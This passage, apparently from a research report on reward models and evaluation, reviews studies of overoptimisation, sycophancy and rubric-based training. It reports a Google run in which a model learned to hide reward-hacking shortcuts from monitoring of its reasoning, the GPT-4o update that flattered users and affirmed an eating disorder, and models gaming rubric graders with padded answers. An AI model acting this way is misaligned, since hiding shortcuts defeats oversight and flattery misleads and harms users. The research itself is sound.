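Other researchers have tried to remove misleading features from the reward model. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), gold scores fell during training with ordinary reward models but kept pace with the predicted reward under a new design called CausalRM. Correcting for a single feature is less promising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and found that correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores.

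### Does test accuracy predict the tuned model?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for this practice: reward models with the same test loss were about equally robust to best-of-n optimization, whether that loss came from model size or more data. However, all their reward models were trained using the same gold model and the same kind of text.

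The link between a reward model's benchmark score and the results of tuning with it is weaker across models from different developers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher scores on RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models, correlated with worse results after tuning.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They then used reward models in two ways. In the first, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the results, so the benchmark predicted performance well in this use.

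In the second, they used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, by reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These had started from a different language model than the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts.

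The contrast fits Gao and colleagues' account. Choosing among 16 answers applies only mild pressure (a d of 1.4), so the answers remain typical of the starting model. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model, and a reward model built on a different language model may be less reliable on the text that results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the top reward model itself. They measured success mainly by scores on tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, not by asking people.

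Two studies from 2026 found similar gaps for model judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost equal accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%). They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the reward rose steadily in both cases. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

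Lai and colleagues think the difference lay in the judges' reasons. In one of their examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer over a clinical one, but gives the answer's bulleted list as the reason. A model trained by such a judge could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave a wrong reason for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B for 20.1%. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them, so these figures depend on one model's judgements. Two judges are also too few to establish the cause.

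In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to compare short stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the test set at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator gave higher ratings to the story-writing models trained with verdict-only judges.

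One of their results looks very much like overoptimisation. Training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. The writer tuned on the trained judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run, below the 542 of a writer tuned on the untrained judge. On the usual Elo scale, with a gap of 302 points, the gold evaluator would rate the writer's peak version above its final one about 85% of the time.

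The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less reliable. The gold evaluator also gave verdicts without reasoning and came from the same model family, so it may have shared the verdict-only judges' preferences. It agreed with the votes of Reddit readers on 79% of human-written story pairs, but no one checked its verdicts on the tuned writers' stories against human judgements. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

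Accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models, but it is a poor basis for trusting one in training. Lee and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with human raters.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Large developers still run into this problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident at Google involving *reward hacking*, earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Models such as Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to see whether a model is planning a shortcut. In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

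During training, the model became less likely to mention the shortcuts it took, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled.

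This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run. A developer who read only the reasoning from that first run would have concluded that the shortcuts were disappearing. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, since the reasoning is useful for finding shortcuts only while the model gains nothing by hiding them there.

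## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, a training mistake at OpenAI reached the public, unlike Google's, which stayed inside a small experimental run. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter people and agree with them far too readily. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for answers that win a person's approval at the expense of being true or useful.

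According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

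| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published a first, short account |
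| Friday 2 May | Published a second, more detailed account |

### What changed in training

OpenAI tuned GPT-4o by reinforcement learning, using several rewards that measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for its models, and whether users liked it. The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

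OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not publish how it weighted the signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how this might happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. With 20% of the weight on user ratings, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.90 against 0.66. If that weight rises to 60% and the individual scores stay the same, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 against 0.70.

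The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user feels on reading an answer, usually before acting on it. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed.

### The checks before the launch

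OpenAI had run several kinds of check. Its offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of real users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

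The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy.

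OpenAI therefore had to weigh good quantitative results against a few testers' unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### A missing test and a misleading reward

Two things failed here, and only one of them counts against replacing people with automatic evaluation. The offline evaluations missed sycophancy because nobody had built them to measure it, though they may have measured mathematics and coding accurately. A person in open conversation with a model can notice a problem that no one thought to test for. The expert testers came closest to doing this, although they couldn't name the problem.

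The thumbs ratings and the A/B test failed in a different way, because they came from people. Users rewarded the flattery during training and then approved of the result before launch, so more ratings of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update. The A/B test was also a poor check on this model because it counted thumbs ratings, which the update had made a training target. Tencent's translation system had a similar advantage when the organisers ranked it with metrics close to the reward it was trained on.

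All this assumes that users do reward flattery. OpenAI said only that their feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and published no figures.

### How strongly people's choices favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five adapted their answers to what the user seemed to want to hear. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

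To test whether human preferences encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, then used the labels in a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. Its effect was small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

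Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They compared answers that corrected the user with persuasive answers that agreed, each of which a reward model had picked from 4,096 candidates. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because it favored fuller answers and the bare corrections gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

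Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They could not look anything up and did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so the experiment tested whether people can recognise a convincing falsehood, not whether they enjoy hearing that they are right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automatic grader to score how far each answer in three large collections of human preferences agreed with the user. One collection came from Anthropic's crowdworkers and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers to their own questions. The third came from Community Alignment, a project that recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

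| Source of preferences | Chosen answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap when the user's moral claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The last column covers only claims about morality or personal relationships that the grader considered invalid. It gives the share of chosen answers that agreed more, minus the share that agreed less.

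Overall, people favoured agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not simply teach models to flatter. But of the three collections, Chatbot Arena most resembles OpenAI's thumbs data, because its voters judge answers to their own questions, and they strongly preferred agreement when they were morally in the wrong. The collections also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so the contrast between Chatbot Arena and the other two may have other causes.

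### Flattering advice and its effects

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested whether agreement that pleases people also harms them. The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases, according to a model judge that the researchers had checked against people.

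One writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from the forum and read one reply, which either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. One also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of chat. The 2025 preprint had reported only the first and last experiments.

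The table gives the effect of a flattering reply, compared with a disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Willingness to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
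| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Flattery made people less willing to apologise or put things right, yet they rated the flattering replies higher and trusted their source more. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly changed flattery's effect on how participants judged themselves.

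The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. In the live chats, nobody independently established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to judge themselves favourably. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended immediately afterwards, not what they later did.

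The result for ratings is more secure, because it holds in all three experiments and doesn't depend on who was at fault. A developer who tunes an assistant on ratings, or on how often people come back, will reward flattery in conversations like these. Such tuning doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic, however. Sharma and colleagues found that choosing the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured, while reinforcement learning increased some forms. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

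### What OpenAI did next

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and add tests for sycophancy to the launch process. It kept user ratings but said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

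OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored answers to typical conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model, a drop of 64%. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

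The fixed test alone would be weak evidence, since OpenAI had trained the model to lower a very similar score. The figures from real conversations are stronger evidence because they include requests that nobody selected for a test. But OpenAI did not say how it graded those answers, and a grader similar to the one used in training could miss the same problems. OpenAI compared its automatic grader for factual errors with people and found 75% agreement, but it reported no such comparison for sycophancy.

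### Testing for a known fault

Automatic tests can catch the kind of fault seen in GPT-4o once developers know to look for it, and they need not reward flattery as users do. In blind comparisons, users preferred the answers of Grok 4.1, a model from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, 64.78% of the time, according to Botcrawl. Yet The Decoder reports that on xAI's own automatic test, sycophancy rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering, and Gizmodo gives 0.23 for the version that does not. The test thus found a problem despite favourable user ratings, which OpenAI's launch process had failed to do. xAI released the model anyway, so such a test protects users only if the developer is prepared to act on the result.

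Small changes to an evaluator can help too. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. With this change, the reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers than it did without the request.

By 2026, researchers could measure the fault more carefully. The grader built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues first checks whether the user's claim is valid, then rates the model's answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. It flags the answer if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. A model therefore loses no marks for agreeing with a user who is right. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 answers, and experts' verdicts on 93% of another 99.

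They used it to test 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement. The rate of undue agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the average rate by seven percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A developer who tests a model without such profiles could badly underestimate how much it will flatter users when it has stored information about them.

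An automatic evaluator can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for attractive qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 such qualities, and on opposite rubrics for comparison. Undue agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones. They picked the 20 qualities because they expected them to encourage flattery, and 20 chosen at random had mixed effects. The experiment shows that well-meant rubrics can encourage flattery, but it did not measure how often this happens in commercial training.

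Tuning a model to lower its sycophancy score risks making it needlessly harsh, since harsh answers can also score low. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" answers, which discourage or dismiss the user, or moralise. OpenAI checks for a similar fault, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessarily judgmental caveats. Developers can measure both sycophancy and harshness automatically, but they still need people to decide whether disagreement is helpful or merely discouraging.

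## Health answers graded against doctors' criteria

Whether a rubric encourages good answers depends largely on who writes it and what they include. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical advice in which doctors wrote the criteria and a language model checks whether each answer meets them. Developers soon began using similar rubrics to train models too.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

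HealthBench tests a model on 5,000 conversations about health. In each one, the model must answer the last message from the user, who is either a patient or a health professional. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI generated some of the conversations artificially, took others from sessions in which people tried to make models fail, and selected the conversations for difficulty.

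OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, reports that these rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion may, for example, call for a necessary fact or plain language instead of jargon, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

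Each criterion carries a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes something the answer should avoid. GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion, one at a time, and a program computes

score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C, and the rubric has four criteria (the example and its points are invented):

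- tells the parent to get urgent medical care: +10
- asks about feeding and drowsiness: +6
- explains how to take the temperature again: +4
- suggests giving the baby aspirin: −8

The positive points add up to 20. Three answers might score as follows.

| Answer | Criteria met | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urgent care, temperature, aspirin | 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 | 30% |
| B | Urgent care | 10 | 50% |
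| C | Feeding and drowsiness, temperature | 6 + 4 = 10 | 50% |

Answer A would have scored 70% without the aspirin. B and C get the same score, although C never tells the parent to seek urgent care.

### How well the grader matches doctors

To check GPT-4.1's verdicts, OpenAI had doctors grade answers against 34 *consensus criteria*, which apply to many conversations. One is whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 verdicts that 186 doctors gave on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, an answer and a criterion.

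They cite agreement of 55% to 75%, both among doctors and between GPT-4.1 and doctors. These figures are probably not plain percentages of matching verdicts, since the doctors were unanimous in 77.5% of cases. OpenAI's main measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". The doctors' verdict was "met" 77% of the time, but a grader that always answered "met" would score only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709.

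GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, but the doctors disagreed fairly often. They split in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals and 30.0% of cases about whether the answer should have asked for more information. Differences between individual doctors, such as being consistently strict or lenient, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations might make the doctors' verdicts somewhat more consistent, although most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

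The doctors' verdicts also cover only the 34 shared criteria, while most HealthBench criteria each apply to just one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused the grader to assess the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. In that study, 85% of the 41,180 criteria applied to 3,474 summaries were specific to one conversation. The grader's agreement with doctors on the shared criteria is therefore only indirect evidence of its accuracy on most of what it checks.

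### What the doctors still decide

In HealthBench, doctors decide what makes an answer good and how much each criterion matters, and the model only answers a series of narrow questions. An ordinary model judge chooses the criteria itself as well as judging the answer. If a HealthBench score looks wrong, a developer can find the criterion responsible and ask a doctor about it. A developer can't trace a reward model's score this way because it is a single number.

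The doctors no longer read the answers. An answer could meet every criterion and still contain an invented drug interaction, or put the urgent advice after two pages of background. A doctor would object to either fault, but the score would not change unless a criterion covered it. Negative criteria help only with faults that someone predicted. By one estimate, 76.1% of HealthBench's weight is for content an answer should contain, and only 22.5% is for correctness and for avoiding unwanted content.

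HealthBench also uses conversations fixed in advance, so it cannot reveal the problem described in Reiter's survey, where real users gave models confused accounts of their symptoms. Patients do not judge which answers are clear or useful to them.

In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Becker's' *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Its scores include an adjustment for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results from September 2026:

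| Model | HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

The grader for the Claude models was OpenAI's own GPT-5.4, so family bias could affect the small gaps near the top.

### Rubrics as training targets

Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. A medical question may have many good answers, and rubrics gave developers a way to score them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, using a reference answer for each.

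One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The rubric awards five points for using the right formula and five for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. It awards fewer points for explaining why the first dose should be only partial and for showing the calculation. These criteria all come from the reference answer, so a model would be trained to repeat any mistake in it.

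Gunjal and colleagues used the rubrics to tune a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In one version, the grader checked each criterion and a program added up the points. In another, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. Training on the single score worked slightly better overall and improved the HealthBench result by up to 31% relative to training on scores given without a rubric.

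A further experiment compared rubrics by doctors and by models. Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10 with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
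| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

So models could write rubrics as useful as the doctors' when they had a good answer to work from. But the test favoured rubric training, because HealthBench also grades with rubrics and, in the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and test answers. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a better check. On it, a model tuned on science rubrics did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than one tuned on scores without a rubric.

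Removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference to the HealthBench score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write such criteria badly because writing them requires predicting how another model will fail.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to everyday requests. For each of 130,000 requests, a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read several answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. The same model then scored pairs of answers on every item. For exact requirements, such as including a certain word, it also wrote a small program to check them. A smaller model was then trained to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher weighted total.

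They compared this with training on the verdicts of leading reward models and on the verdicts of the same judge without a checklist. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
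| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist and programs | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only source that improved all five results. Training on the same judge's preferences without a checklist made the model worse on every test. The programs account for only part of the difference, since the model still scored 73.8 on FollowBench when trained without them.

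The paper's title is too strong, however. The first three tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, which a checklist spells out. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which compare general chat answers, the Skywork reward model did better, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Neither this study nor Gunjal and colleagues' reports human ratings of the tuned models' answers.

### Criteria written by models

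Doctors' time is the most expensive part of HealthBench, so developers have good reason to let models write the criteria. A model that is simply asked for a rubric tends to write repetitive criteria. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined an existing collection in which most rubrics had at least seven criteria. When they deleted some criteria at random and retrained an evaluator on the rest, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points.

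The researchers' own method starts from two answers, one already marked as preferred. A model analyses both, quoting the passages that support each point, and writes a short list of criteria to explain the preference. The researchers keep the list only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer. They trained one model to write such lists and another to apply them, each on 3,000 examples.

Their 14-billion-parameter version averaged 88.3% on three sets of preference pairs, compared with 81.4% for the best conventional reward model they tested. On RewardBench alone, the conventional model scored higher, 95.1% to 92.8%. All three sets measure agreement with preferences between existing answers, so they do not test how tuning on the criteria affects a model.

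This approach also changes who decides what counts as good. The criteria explain existing preferences, and in UltraFeedback, one of the collections used here, those preferences came from a language model. One model may then write rules to justify another model's choices, and a third may apply them, without anyone having decided that the rules are right.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Viswanathan and colleagues found that some of their models learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. In response, the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without off-topic material.

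Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues also work, studied the problem in detail in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They tuned another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the grader's verdicts.

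On the untuned model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. Training made this difference much more serious. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader newly marked as met during training. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the whole panel rejected 39% of these early in the medical training and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

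The graders made similar mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, only implied what the criterion required, or made a statement on roughly the right subject. The HealthBench score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

A better grader did not solve the problem, because the rubrics themselves left things out. When the three panel models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they preferred the model tuned with GPT-OSS-120B to the untuned one on 85.8% of questions. When they compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the untuned model on 78.4%. Their ratings on seven-point scales suggest why:

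| Quality | Change after tuning |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

In a sample of the training rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including particular content. The tuned model wrote longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between this weighting and the changes in the answers as a correlation, because they did not train the model on rubrics weighted differently.

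*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the way points are added up. In the fever example, answer C made up for missing the urgent referral by collecting easier points. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics scored this way. Its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the doctors' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the tuned model produced about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that conversation, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text.

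The researchers could detect this incentive before any training by editing the untuned model's answers to 300 medical cases and scoring them again. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Cutting the answers by 42% did not improve the score on the consensus criteria, so length was not the main cause. A penalty for length alone may not prevent the problem.

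For creative writing and general dialogue, two model judges working without rubrics both preferred the rubric-trained model. For science, they disagreed sharply, with GPT-5.6-luna preferring the untuned model in 90.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1.2%. This disagreement is also a reason for caution about Mahmoud and colleagues' result, which depends on model judges working without a rubric, although their three judges agreed on the direction.

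### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses this by grouping related criteria and giving credit only if the answer satisfies the whole group. In the fever example, one group could contain the urgent referral and the avoidance of aspirin, with a combined weight of 18. The other could contain the question about feeding and drowsiness and the temperature instructions, with a combined weight of 10. Answer B, which only tells the parent to get urgent care, would then score 18/28, or 64%, and Answer C would score 10/28, or 36%, so the two would no longer tie.

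The full method also cancels a group's credit if the answer does something disqualifying, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on conversation-specific criteria to 35.0 and the score on consensus criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untuned model's 54.1. The untuned model gave cautious answers that met few of the conversation-specific criteria, so neither model was better on both.

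Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some of the criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty model-written rubrics before training starts. Because a rubric's total score can rise while some of the qualities it measures decline, *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) tracks those qualities separately and changes how it combines them.

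### What doctors thought of the answers

Very few studies have asked doctors to read the output of rubric-trained models. All four training studies above evaluated their tuned models with automatic tests or model judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts on individual criteria and found a macro F1 of about 0.80, within the range of agreement between experts. This result supports their finding about graders' mistakes more than their finding about overall quality, for which the panel had no criteria.

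The most direct evidence from doctors comes from OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI had doctors write answers to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors then reviewed 3,500 answers, comparing the doctors' with those from several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the doctors and the older models on qualities such as accuracy, communication and completeness. They also found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed.

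This shows that a model can do well on OpenAI's health rubrics and also satisfy doctors who read its answers, but not that training on rubrics produced the improvement. OpenAI says that doctors have reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers and that their feedback becomes rubrics for measuring progress, but it doesn't separate the effect of any rubric training from that of other changes to the model. The small models that got worse in the other studies had trained mostly on model-written rubrics, with far less involvement from doctors. The panel compared written answers, so its ratings cannot establish whether patients would make better decisions after reading them.

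## Legal answers: testing whether a model may replace a human reviewer

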